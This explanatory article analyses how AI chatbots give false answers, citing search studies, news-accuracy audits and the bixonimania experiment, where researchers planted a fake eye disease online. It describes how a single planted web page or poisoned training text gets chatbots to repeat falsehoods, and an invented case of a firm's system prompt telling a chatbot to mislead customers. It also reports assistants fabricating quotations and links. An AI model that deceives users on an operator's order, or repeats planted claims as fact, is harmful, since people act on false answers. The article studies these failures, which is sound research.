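# False answers from AI chatbots: retrieval errors, confabulation and deliberate disinformation, and what they do to users' beliefs

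## How a chatbot comes to say something false

A chatbot is a program that answers people in ordinary language. Researchers also use the wider term "conversational agent", which covers talking robots. A modern chatbot uses a language model, which a company has trained on large amounts of text until it can continue a text plausibly. People ask chatbots about nearly everything, and some of the answers are false.

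Looking things up is the most common use of chatbots among Americans. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*. About half used chatbots, and about a quarter used them every day. In a chart from the same survey, Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), 42% used chatbots to search for information and 13% used them for news. Six in ten adults read AI summaries, the answers a language model writes that appear above a search engine's ordinary results. Since only half use chatbots, at least roughly one adult in ten reads machine-written answers without using a chatbot. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that weekly use of chatbots for news rose internationally from 7% to 10% in a year, though only 1% of people called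 a chatbot their main source.

*Unavoidable Social Contagion of False Memory From Robots to Humans* (Huang, Cheng and Rajaram, 2023, *American Psychologist*) lists three ways a conversational agent may come to give a false answer. It may "unintentionally retrieve misinformation from human knowledge databases", "confabulate responses", or "purposefully spread disinformation for political purposes".

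That division is a good one, but its terms need clear definitions before they can be used to sort real cases. Misinformation is false or misleading information, whatever the intention behind it. Disinformation is misinformation that somebody spreads on purpose. The source base of an answer is the training text plus any documents or web pages the system fetches for the question. Retrieval means fetching such pages when the user asks and writing the answer from them. A retrieval error is a false answer that comes from repeating or misreading something in the source base, so repeating an old myth from the training text counts as much as repeating a bad web page. Confabulation is a plausible answer that nothing in the source base supports; most engineers and journalists call it hallucination. In the remaining route, someone uses the chatbot to mislead. Huang and colleagues mention political purposes,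 but the motive can also be money.

### How an answer is made

Developers train a chatbot's model by having it predict the next word throughout an enormous body of text and adjusting its internal numbers after each miss. The trained model holds patterns from the text but no copy of the documents that it could look up, and its knowledge stops at a cut-off date. Training is the first point at which retrieval errors can arise, because the model can repeat a false claim that occurs often enough in the text.

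The company that runs the chatbot then adds a system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before every conversation and that users normally don't see. Most of these instructions are mundane and cover tone, forbidden topics and when to use which tool. But whoever controls the system prompt can also use it to tell the model to mislead users deliberately, and whoever controls the training can train the model to do so.

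When a user asks a question, the model either starts writing an answer or sends a request to a search tool. According to *Web search tool*, a developer page from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, the model searches for recent events, current prices and other facts that change, and answers directly on established facts. Developers can use the system prompt to encourage either choice.

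Chatbots differ widely in how often they search the web. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 prompts, from conversations donated by volunteers, to models from four companies. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of them, DeepSeek's model for 584, xAI's Grok 4.3 for 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. The models' search instructions explain some of this variation. When the researchers gave an older OpenAI model, o4-mini, the search instructions of GPT-5.3-chat, its searches fell from 634 to 478. That is still more than three times as many as GPT-5.3-chat made under the same instructions, so most of the difference between those two models comes from the models themselves.

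The wording of the question also matters. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) gave five commercial models, none of them new, 200 multiple-choice questions about news from two days in November 2025 and 200 about common knowledge. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast did well, searching on at least 90% of the news questions and 1% of the common-knowledge questions, while Mistral Small searched on only 20% of the news questions. However, more than half of the news questions contained a time cue, such as a year or the word "recent". Pathirage and Srijomkwan scored each model by counting the news questions on which it searched and answered correctly, subtracting those on which it skipped the search and had no sound answer, and dividing by the total. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast scored 0.83 to 0.85 on questions with a time cue but only 0.57 to 0.58 on those without one,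 and many everyday questions about things that change contain no time cue. Each model ran only once per question, and the prompts differed somewhat between vendors, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

A chatbot can make many more errors when it skips a search. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), error rates on fresh US and Canadian news rose by 31 to 46 percentage points with search switched off, and Grok 4 went from 0.8 errors a day to 12.2. Those questions concerned events later than the training text, so this is close to a worst case, and the increase should be far smaller for settled facts. A model that lacks the answer can also say that it does not know, as the five models in Pathirage and Srijomkwan's test did on 43% to 77% of the news questions with search off. When they did answer, between a fifth and a third of their answers were wrong,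 even though the correct answer was among the options they were given.

If the model does search, it turns the question into short queries. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a researcher who asks about new cancer drugs that target a molecule called CCR8. The first query might be "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", and later ones build on what came back. In the donated conversations, Amani and colleagues found a median of two queries per prompt for Claude and four for Grok. The search engines behind the chatbots returned a limited number of pages and strongly favoured certain sites. The system then adds text from these pages to the model's input, alongside the conversation. This is the second point at which retrieval errors can arise, and there is more room for them here than at the first. The page may be out of date, a joke, or about another place with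 the same name, or the model may misread a correct page.

The model then writes its answer one word or piece of a word at a time, choosing each to fit the text before it. It does this whether or not the source base contains the answer. When the answer is missing, the model can still confabulate, producing a fluent sentence that looks like an answer.

Finally, Claude's search tool attaches citations to claims, each giving a page's address, its title and up to 150 characters of its text. These citations look like footnotes but are a less reliable guide to where a claim came from. Amani and colleagues traced a fair number of claims to pages that the search had returned but the answer did not cite, and found that claims with no source page were often inaccurate. OpenAI tells users to open the cited source and check that it supports the answer.

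Searching generally improves a chatbot's answers. On the prompts for which GPT-5.3-chat chose to search, Amani and colleagues scored its factual accuracy at 3.50 out of 5, against 2.81 for the same prompts with search disabled. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which searched for nearly every prompt, scored slightly lower with search (3.29) than without (3.41). Searching reduces a model's need to guess, but it also gives the model more unvetted web pages to repeat.

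### One wrong answer, three ways

In an invented example, the Harbour Museum used to open every day but now closes on Mondays. On Sunday evening, a visitor to the city asks a chatbot whether the museum will be open the next day.

The chatbot makes a retrieval error if, for example, its search finds a three-year-old travel guide that lists daily opening hours of ten to five, and it answers, "The museum is open on Monday from 10 a.m. to 5 p.m."

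Suppose instead that the chatbot does not search for the museum's hours. Its training text mentions the museum a few times, in connection with a ship, but never gives the hours. Many museums open at ten and close at five, so the chatbot confabulates the answer, "The museum is open on Monday from 10 a.m. to 5 p.m."

The chatbot might instead belong to a firm that sells walking tours ending at the museum. Because Monday bookings are poor, the firm has added a line to the system prompt telling the chatbot to assure customers that the museum opens every day. The chatbot gives the same false answer as before, but this time it is disinformation because the firm is deliberately misleading customers.

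The visitor cannot tell from the sentence alone which of these happened. A citation helps only sometimes. If the confabulated answer includes a link, the linked page will not contain the hours, and a careful reader who clicks will notice. But a reader who checks the retrieval error will find the travel guide, which confirms it. The tour firm's chatbot may show no link at all. The museum can ask the travel guide's publisher to correct the page, but that would do nothing about the tour firm and might not help a chatbot that never searched.

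### Planted lies and data voids

Some false answers involve both a retrieval error and deliberate disinformation. Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, describes an example in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Germain published an article on a personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, with Germain first, and cited an imaginary contest in South Dakota. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's AI were repeating the ranking when asked. According to Germain, companies use the same trick to promote themselves on topics such as health products and personal finance.

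Germain lied on purpose, but the chatbot fetched a page and repeated it, just as in the case of the old travel guide. The answer is therefore disinformation in its origin and a retrieval error in its mechanism. Knowing the origin helps establish who is responsible, and engineers need to know the mechanism to stop it happening again.

The trick worked so quickly because nobody else had written about the subject. In *Data Voids*, Golebiewski and boyd (2018) named this weakness a data void, a question on which so few reliable pages exist that a few false ones can dominate the results. Some voids are permanent, like the one around Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of roughly 500 people. There is little about it online beyond automatically generated listings. Other voids open suddenly, as one did when a gunman attacked a church in Sutherland Springs in November 2017. Hardly anyone had ever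 searched for the town before. Within hours, people on Twitter and Reddit had pushed a claim tying the town and the gunman to "Antifa", the far-left movement, onto the first page of search results. Newsweek then ran a headline about the claim, and the search page cut off the words that attributed it to far-right media.

Golebiewski and boyd observe that even headlines meant to debunk a rumour can spread it in a void. Something similar may have happened in Germain's story. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider later tried to take the hot dog title with a rival fake article and failed. Germain thinks this was probably because the original ranking had by then gained support from other pages that mentioned it, including a BBC article explaining that it was false. This is a guess from a single case, but it agrees with Golebiewski and boyd's advice that somebody has to write good pages to fill a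 void, because deleting bad pages leaves it open for new ones.

When a search engine returns a list of links for a data void, a topic with few or no reliable pages, the searcher can at least see that the only source is an unknown website. A chatbot reduces that list to a sentence, which can hide how weak the source is. If there are no pages on the topic at all, the chatbot is more likely to confabulate an answer than to repeat a false one from a website.

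### Whether a falsehood needs a liar

Research on misinformation developed around what people knew, what they wanted and why they passed things on. The confabulated opening hours did not come from anyone who believed them or wanted to spread them. In *New sources of inaccuracy?*, a commentary in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, Shao (2025) asks whether such output is misinformation or merely a technical error. Confabulations count as misinformation under Shao's definition, which covers any content that contradicts the best available evidence, whether it comes from ignorance, accident or deceit. Shao treats disinformation as the intentional part of misinformation.

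Shao argues that AI hallucinations should be treated separately from human falsehoods because they arise differently. The supply side of Shao's framework borrows the Swiss cheese model from safety engineering, in which an accident happens when the holes in several slices line up. Here the slices are flawed training data, an opaque training process, and weak checks on what reaches the user. Shao also arranges inaccuracies on a ring according to how much control people had over them. Deepfakes and badly worded prompts lie where human control is strong, near the distortions caused by well-meant safeguards, such as generated images that misrepresent who made up a historical or social group. Hallucinations are on the far side, where a person starts the process but nobody chooses the particular falsehood. The demand side of the framework concerns how people receive these inaccuracies. Shao suspects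 that fluency and an authoritative tone make hallucinations persuasive, but says the idea still needs testing.

Shao opens by calling hallucinations a distinct form of misinformation but ends by calling them different from misinformation, and only the opening agrees with the definition. Shao's leading example of a hallucination is from February 2025, when Google's AI-generated summaries, called AI Overviews, presented an April Fools' joke about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. But this was a retrieval error, because the system repeated a claim from a web page in its source base. The distinction matters in practice because people can find and label a joke page, but they can't do this for a confabulation, which has no source page.

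*Beyond Misinformation* (Shao, 2025), an earlier version of the argument, cites the communication scholar Schäfer for the view that the line between misinformation and disinformation blurs when a machine produces the falsehood. The line blurs less if we ask what each person intended, and we can do that without considering the chatbot's own intentions. The travel guide's author meant no harm. The tour firm did, and so did Germain, though in a good cause.

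### From a false answer to an action

For a false answer to do harm, someone has to ask the question, get the false answer, believe it, remember it and act on it. The idea of such a chain is old. The psychologist William McGuire listed twelve steps between a persuasive message and a lasting change in behaviour, and in the summary in The Communication Initiative's *Information-Processing Paradigm* a person reaches each step only by getting through all the earlier ones. As a formula, the five links give

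P(harm) = P(asks) × P(false answer) × P(believes) × P(remembers) × P(acts),

where each probability after the first applies only to people who have come through every earlier link. To see how fast a chain like this thins out, put in some numbers, all of them made up. In a city of a million adults, 2% ask about the Harbour Museum's Monday hours, which makes 20,000 people. One in ten gets a false answer: 2,000. Half of those believe it: 1,000. On the day, 60% of the believers still remember it: 600. A quarter of these make the trip and find the doors shut, which comes to 150 people.

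Multiplying the rates for each link is sound only if each rate was measured among people who had come through the earlier links, and usually it wasn't. One team counts false answers, another surveys the public about trust, and a third tests memory in a laboratory. Multiplying their results treats the links as independent, but people who use chatbots are more likely to trust them. Reuters Institute found that 44% of users trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users and 20% of the general public. Using the 20% figure for the third link would therefore understate it by more than half, assuming that general trust translates into belief in a particular answer, which is uncertain.

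The subject of the question also affects more than one link. On an obscure subject, a false answer is more likely, and the user is less likely to know that it is false. Suppose (these numbers are also invented) that half of the 20,000 questions are about well-known museums, where 2% of answers are false and 20% of the people who get a false answer believe it. The other half are about obscure museums, where the figures are 18% and 80%. The averages are still 10% and 50%, but the number of people who believe a false answer is now 40 plus 1,440, or 1,480, compared with the 1,000 we got by multiplying the averages.

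Checking an answer against its source should help keep users from believing a false one. Across 27 countries and territories, 4% of respondents told the Reuters Institute that they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19% from search engines. The chatbot figure is low partly because only 9% of respondents used chatbots for news. Among those users, more than four in ten say they click through regularly, though people may well overstate this habit.

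The links also don't always come in order. *Psychological processes underlying persuasion* cites evidence that people's attitudes can change without their learning what a message contained, and that they can learn the content without changing their attitudes. Memory and belief can also diverge. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, warnings that an item might be wrong did not keep it out of people's memories. A tourist who reads the answer and leaves at once for the museum hardly needs to remember it.

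## The invented disease that chatbots described as real

In early 2024, the medical researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström, who works at Sweden's University of Gothenburg, and her colleagues invented an eye condition called bixonimania. They published a few pages about it to see whether chatbots would treat it as real, and several did. Because the team wrote all the early pages about the condition, the spread of this falsehood is unusually easy to trace.

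In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says the idea came from lecturing to students, mostly in medicine and psychology. She says few of them knew where a language model's training text comes from. Much of it comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has copied web pages since 2007. She wanted to put a new word on the web and trace how it got into the models.

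### The planted pages

According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, the team published two blog posts on Medium, the first in March 2024, and two papers on a preprint server, where researchers post studies before other scientists have reviewed them. Osmanovic Thunström put a university and a researcher's name on the papers because she expected AI systems to rank such sources highly. Even so, she thought the systems might at most pick up the disease's name from the blog posts, and that some filter would stop the preprints.

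The preprint *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024) went online on 26 April, eleven days after the team submitted it. Its abstract describes a disorder that turns the eyelids pink, affects about 1 person in 90,000 and may be linked to blue light. A computer program supposedly recognised it in photographs with 92% accuracy. The other preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), went online on 6 May and reports a randomised trial in which people sat near a blue lamp for up to twelve hours a day. After four weeks, the pink of their eyelids had deepened by 15%.

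Anyone who read either paper carefully would have seen that it was fake. The lead author of both is Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, which Osmanovic Thunström translates as "the Lying Loser", and he works at a university that does not exist. The title of the trial paper ends with "an RCT with an r-BS design". The results section of the machine-learning paper includes the statement "this entire paper is made up", and the trial's participants were "fifty made-up individuals". Some of them had skin of Fitzpatrick types Q and Z, though the real scale runs from I to VI. The stated funder was the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, "for its work in advanced trickery", and the team thanked a professor at Starfleet Academy for lending them a laboratory aboard the USS Enterprise. Both papers also describe light of 500 to 700 nanometres as blue, though that range runs from green to red.

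### What the chatbots answered

In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot wrote that "Bixonimania is indeed an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. ChatGPT helped users work out whether their symptoms matched the condition. Smithsonian magazine takes these examples from a feature in the journal Nature. La Nación (2026) adds that Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, gave the prevalence as one person in 90,000.

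Some of these answers are stronger evidence than others that the planted pages had reached the chatbots. Copilot's sentence would fit any unfamiliar disease, so the model could have confabulated it from the name alone. Gemini's mention of blue light is more specific, but it would be weak evidence if the user's question had mentioned blue light. Perplexity's figure of 1 in 90,000 is the strongest evidence, because it matches the abstract of the machine-learning paper and a model is very unlikely to guess it.

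The answers also depended on how people asked. Some were replies to questions that named bixonimania, others to questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light. When Osmanovic Thunström described only pink eyelids, she got more ordinary suggestions, such as allergies and conjunctivitis (inflammation of the eye's surface). Bixonimania came up only after she had ruled those out, said she spent a lot of time in front of a screen and mentioned blue-light glasses, and even then it came after other pigmentation disorders.

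Nature published Chris Stokel-Walker's feature on 7 April 2026. Three days later, the preprint server withdrew the trial paper by Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024), *Bixonimania*, citing "fabricated and non-authentic content". The paper had been online for 23 months. Several chatbots then began to give correct answers. By then, a search for the word would have found news reports about the hoax, and later a Wikipedia article. Previously, it would have found little besides the team's own pages. Golebiewski and boyd's advice to fill a data void with good pages seems to have worked here, although the withdrawal came so soon after the feature that the effects of the withdrawal and the new pages are hard to separate.

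### A citation in a medical journal

The falsehood also got into research by people. In November 2024, the peer-reviewed journal Cureus published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* by Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, who work in the dermatology department of a medical college in Mullana, India. They studied 250 patients with periorbital melanosis (POM), the medical name for dark circles around the eyes, and found that those with severe dark circles averaged 6.6 hours of screen time a day, compared with 3.1 for those with mild ones. In discussing screens, they cited the trial preprint and wrote that "Bixonimania is an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure" and that research on the mechanism was under way. The preprint's full title, including the "r-BS design", was in their reference list, where any reviewer or editor could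 have read it.

The editor-in-chief of Cureus retracted the paper on 30 March 2026, eight days before Nature's feature appeared. The journal lists the notice under the authors' names, as Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2026), *Retraction*. According to the notice, the editorial staff lost confidence in the work's "accuracy or provenance" because of three irrelevant references, one of them to a fictitious disease. The authors disagree with the decision. In their favour, the measurements came from the hospital's patients, and none of them depends on the sentence about bixonimania. But people who had read the preprint could hardly have cited it in earnest, so an editor may reasonably wonder what else in the paper went unchecked.

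It isn't known how the dermatologists came to cite the preprint. Osmanovic Thunström suspects that researchers now rely on AI tools and no longer read their sources. The dermatologists could also have found the preprint in an ordinary literature search and read only the abstract. Smithsonian magazine writes that "some scientists" cited the hoax, but Osmanovic Thunström describes only one published paper that did, and guesses that reviewers caught others.

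Whatever its origin, the citation gave the false claim a much better source. Osmanovic Thunström says that language models treated the condition as more credible after a peer-reviewed journal mentioned it, which is plausible, but she gives no before-and-after figures. A user who followed a chatbot's link to the Cureus paper would have found real doctors confirming the answer, much as the outdated travel guide confirmed the wrong opening hours in the museum example.

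### How the warnings got lost

The team created a data void by using an invented word, then filled it with their own pages. If they had claimed instead that screens cause conjunctivitis, their four pages would have competed with many others from hospitals and eye specialists.

The jokes that should have made up for this were missing from the abstract, which the server displayed on its summary page for Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues (2024), *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania*. The admission that the paper is made up comes about halfway through the full text. A chatbot that worked from the abstract, or from a short extract in its search results, would not have received that warning.

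A chatbot that received the whole paper would have had to summarize it in a few sentences. Most of the text describes methods and results in a serious tone, and a summary could easily omit the words "made up". This explanation is an inference, since the published accounts do not record which passages the chatbots fetched in 2024. A dermatologist who reads only abstracts would also have missed the warning.

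### Invented terms in a controlled test

Accounts of the bixonimania experiment do not report how many questions the team asked or how many answers were sound, so we cannot calculate an error rate from them. A study from the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York, published in August 2025, does provide rates. For *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 fictional patient cases, each containing one invented detail, such as a laboratory test, a physical sign or a disease. They tested six language models on the cases under three settings, producing 5,400 answers, and counted an answer as a hallucination if the model elaborated on the invented detail.

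Under ordinary settings, the models did so in 66% of cases on average. When Omar and colleagues added a line to the prompt reminding the model that the information might be inaccurate, the average fell to 44%. The rate for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, fell from 53% to 23%. They also tried setting the "temperature", which controls how much chance enters into the choice of each word, to zero. This made no significant difference, so chance alone did not explain the errors.

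In Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, senior author Eyal Klang says that the reminder cut the errors "nearly in half". That overstates the average drop, which was a third, and slightly understates the drop for GPT-4o. The reminder is worth adding because it takes only one sentence, but the models still accepted more than four in ten of the invented terms with it. It might also make a model doubt rare diseases, so anyone who uses it should test it on real terms too.

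Newer models do not always do better. In a 2026 follow-up study in the journal npj Digital Medicine, GPT-5 elaborated on the invented details in 65% of cases, compared with 53% for GPT-4o, according to the software vendor Respan. GPT-5 is now an old model, so its result is not an estimate of the rate for current ones.

A single error rate also mixes trivial errors with dangerous ones. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, put 100 questions about orthodontics to five models, 45 of which named something that does not exist. They sorted the errors by severity, reasoning that a clinician would act quite differently on a made-up citation than on a made-up treatment protocol. The 66% in the Mount Sinai study covers any elaboration, whether or not it could have hurt the patient.

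The Mount Sinai study differs from the bixonimania experiment because no source supported its invented terms. They came from the prompt, so the models were confabulating. Perplexity's figure of 1 in 90,000 was a retrieval error, because Perplexity repeated it from a planted page. The Mount Sinai rates suggest that someone who typed "bixonimania" into a chatbot in 2024 might well have got a confident description even if the bixonimania team had published nothing. The team could have measured this with another invented word kept off the web, but neither Scientific American nor Smithsonian magazine mentions such a comparison. The questions about symptoms are therefore clearer evidence that the planted pages affected the answers. The user never supplied the word in those questions, so it must have come from the planted pages or from something that repeated them.

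Omar and colleagues have since tested whether medical wording helps false claims get past AI models' safety filters. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* summarises their study, which *The Lancet Digital Health* published in 2026. The researchers sent 3.4 million prompts to 20 models, using hospital discharge notes, health myths from social media and 300 scenarios that clinicians had approved. The filters could not reliably distinguish true claims from fabricated ones written in familiar clinical language. This supports Osmanovic Thunström's hunch that an academic paper would spread the invented disease's name further than the paper's contents deserved.

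### Live search and training text

A planted page can reach chatbots' answers much faster through live search than through training text. Chatbots picked up Thomas Germain's February 2026 hot dog ranking within a day, so they must have found it through live search, since no company retrains its model overnight. According to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026), Germain wrote the page in 20 minutes, and Gemini repeated it but Claude did not. Claude's search tool may not have returned the page, or the model may have given it little weight, and one test is not enough to determine which.

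Germain also invented a group of traffic police officers famous for their hula-hooping. When the host, Kendra Pierre-Louis, searched Google for the topic during the Scientific American interview, the AI Overview described a Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland who directs traffic with hoops.

The dates suggest that the first bixonimania answers also came from live search. Copilot and Gemini described the condition in April 2024, when the blog posts were a few weeks old and the machine-learning preprint had been online for five days at most. Companies take months to train and release a model, so if the planted pages shaped those answers at all, the chatbots must have retrieved them when they were asked.

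Osmanovic Thunström gives more weight to Common Crawl and training. The pages may well have entered the training text of later models. If so, withdrawing a preprint would not correct a model that had already learned from it. One could check whether a model learned from the pages by asking it about eyelids and blue light with search switched off, provided it was trained after 2024 on text that predates news coverage of the hoax.

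There is also evidence that false text can do damage through training. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes an experiment in which Alber and colleagues added medical misinformation to a training set until it made up 0.001% of the whole. Harmful answers to prompts designed to provoke them rose by 4.8%, while the model's scores on standard language tests did not change. In a training text of a trillion words, 0.001% would be ten million words, and the bixonimania team wrote only a few thousand. An invented word needs less text than a false claim about a familiar disease, because no other text competes with it, but how much less is unknown. Someone with one web page and little time could clearly influence a chatbot's answers more easily through live search than through training.

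### Who would ask?

An obvious objection is that nobody asks about a word that does not exist. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* points out that Google searches for Germain's topic show a flat line. Before the publicity, hardly anyone outside the team had a reason to type "bixonimania" either, so the chance that a user would ask the question that could lead to harm was close to zero. The symptom questions weaken this objection only a little, because Osmanovic Thunström had to steer the conversation patiently before the word appeared.

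The objection holds for bixonimania, but the weakness that the hoax exposed remains. People ask many real questions that few independent pages cover, often about what to buy. Germain found chatbots repeating reviews of a medical product that came from a fake study its maker had put online, and drawing financial advice from sponsored articles. He also cites research on requests for the best product of some kind. In roughly 44% of cases, ChatGPT cited a company's own blog post that ranked the company first. Such a ranking is not necessarily false, so the figure is not an error rate, but it shows how often an interested party supplies the answer. States that plant propaganda exploit the same weakness by publishing far more pages.

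Search specialists told Germain that tricks this simple no longer worked on ordinary search engines. Google and OpenAI replied that they knew of the problem and were working on it.

Nobody has identified a patient whom a chatbot misled about bixonimania. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, refers to "misleading users" but names none, and the text is labelled as AI-generated. According to the headline of *'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease*, on the nursing site Nurse.org, ChatGPT diagnosed the condition "to thousands", but Osmanovic Thunström gives no such number.

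The team had consulted doctors and patients beforehand to keep the risk low, and the machine-learning paper recommends only wearing glasses that filter blue light for two weeks. The main danger would have been delayed treatment. The same paper claims that doctors often confuse bixonimania with conjunctivitis, so someone with a real eye infection who believed it might have bought the glasses and waited. Some of the chatbots did recommend seeing an ophthalmologist, who would probably have corrected the mistake. The only people known to have believed the disease was real are the three dermatologists in Mullana and whoever approved their paper at Cureus.

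## Errors in news answers and search summaries

Chatbots often get the news wrong, even though many reporters cover each large story and a chatbot with a search tool can fetch their work. By contrast, almost no one besides the bixonimania team had written about their subject.

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, tested this with the BBC in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries questioned the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They all asked the same 30 questions from real audiences, including "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" and "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" Some added questions about local news. Each broadcaster also asked the assistants to use its own material where possible.

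Journalists then graded more than 3,000 answers, and the main results come from the 2,709 answers to the shared questions. The journalists judged whether the facts and quotations were accurate, whether the cited sources supported the claims, and whether the answer separated opinion from fact. They also checked whether the assistant had slanted the broadcaster's reporting and whether the answer gave enough context to keep a non-expert from being misled. On each point, they rated the answer as having no issues, some issues or significant issues.

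At least one significant issue appeared in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31% of answers, followed by accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). Gemini accounted for many of these issues. It had a significant issue in 76% of its answers, compared with 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity. It had a significant sourcing issue in 72%, while none of the others exceeded 24%. Without Gemini, the overall rate would fall to about 34% and the sourcing rate to about 18%. The four assistants had similar rates of significant accuracy issues, from 18% to 22%.

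The 45% is not the share of answers that were false, because an answer could get every fact right and still fail on sourcing, and 42% of Gemini's answers had no link to a specific page. Some of the grading was strict. The Spanish broadcaster RTVE objected when ChatGPT wrote that the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked "experience", because the source had said "preparation". Asking for the broadcaster's own material, which most users never do, may also have caused some of the errors. In 54% of its answers, Gemini used phrases such as "according to RTVE" without a matching link, which the EBU suspects was only superficial compliance with the request. The broadcasters also have an interest in the result, since they are pressing regulators to act and CBC/Radio-Canada is suing OpenAI.

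The 20% figure for accuracy is therefore a better guide to how often the assistants misinformed people. That is still high for questions that professional newsrooms had already covered.

The models tested are now old. ChatGPT's free version ran on GPT-4o and Gemini's on 2.5 Flash. The broadcasters chose free versions because most people probably use them, but paying users may have got better answers. In an earlier BBC test in December 2024, mostly of paid versions, 51% of the graded answers had a significant issue. The BBC's figure for 2025 was 37%, so the assistants improved even though the BBC had switched to free versions. Significant accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%, which could be chance, as the BBC graded 362 answers in the first test and 237 in the second. The EBU (2025) said in a press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but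 no later round seems to have appeared.

### Where the answers went wrong

Sometimes the search fetches the wrong page. When the German broadcaster ZDF asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Copilot cited a ZDF photo gallery that did not address the question, and passed over ZDF reports that did. Its answer wrongly implied that Musk had stopped advising Donald Trump because of the argument over the salute. When Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, asked ChatGPT who the Pope was, one of the two links in the answer led to Wikipedia's article about Yle.

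A page can also be on the right subject but out of date. When the BBC asked Copilot whether people should worry about bird flu, it replied that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on a BBC article from 2006. The system needed to check the article's date, because a preference for reliable websites would not have excluded the BBC.

Dates matter most in fast-moving stories. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of the answers about deaths in the Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue, compared with 9% of the answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Newsrooms published many reliable pages about the earthquake, but each gave the death toll for a particular day, and Yle's journalists found that assistants often combined articles from different times.

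Some outdated answers probably came from the training text instead. A month after Francis died, Gemini's answer to the Dutch broadcaster NOS named him as Pope and cited no page. Copilot's answer to NOS stated both that Francis was the current Pope and that he had died on 21 April 2025. The first statement may have come from training and the second from the Wikipedia page Copilot cited.

Chatbots can mistake satire for serious reporting. Radio France also asked about Musk's salute, and Gemini based much of its answer on "Charline Explodes the Facts", a comedy segment on the station. It presented a lewd joke about Musk's right arm as fact. The link beside the joke led to a video from The Telegraph, a British newspaper, that did not include the joke, so a reader who clicked would not have learned that the source was a comedian.

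Even when the page is current and serious, the model can misstate its contents. When the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT asked Gemini how Trump had calculated his tariffs, Gemini answered that the tariffs on Canada and Mexico applied to "certain goods, including fentanyl-related items". According to the White House page it cited, Trump imposed them to punish the two countries for doing too little about fentanyl trafficking.

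Finally, an assistant can attribute a claim to a source that never made it. Perplexity found nothing about the salute on the website of GPB, the Georgian public broadcaster, and answered that, according to the site, Musk had not made one. In an answer about a strike by Birmingham's refuse collectors, Perplexity gave three quotations with links to BBC articles. The BBC could not find two of them anywhere, and Perplexity had reworded the third. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with those quotations.

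The two untraceable quotations look like confabulations. The search had found real articles about the strike, but a model can still invent material when it has good sources. Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT also made up links, including some to the broadcasters' own sites. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK worried that readers who found a dead link on a divisive topic would think it had quietly deleted an article. Fortune (2025) reported made-up links in an earlier Columbia University study of AI search tools.

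The assistants could have avoided some errors by saying that they did not know. They declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions.

### Google's AI Overviews

Google puts AI Overviews above its search results, so people see them without choosing to open a chatbot. Google says more than 2 billion people see them. It has also said that they "generally don't hallucinate in the ways that other LLM experiences might", because the system writes them from web pages it has fetched.

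For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) of Washington University in St. Louis ran 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026. An overview appeared for 13.7% of all searches but for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. They used a language model to split 7,491 overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each claim with the text of the cited pages.

The cited pages did not support 11.0% of claims. For 7.0% of claims, none of the cited pages mentioned the point, and for another 2.7%, a cited page contradicted it. One overview, for example, described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, but a page it cited explained that the spacecraft would only loop around the Moon. For the remaining 1.4%, the cited pages disagreed with one another. Two people rechecked 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98.

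Xu and colleagues compared every claim in a Google overview with all the cited pages they could read, and overviews cited a median of eight. The 11% is therefore not explained by claims that are missing from one cited page but appear on another. That explanation is more plausible for audits that check a statement only against the page cited for it. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) did this for health questions and found support for an estimated 56.7% of cited statements. But a reader who clicks the link beside a sentence also checks only that page.

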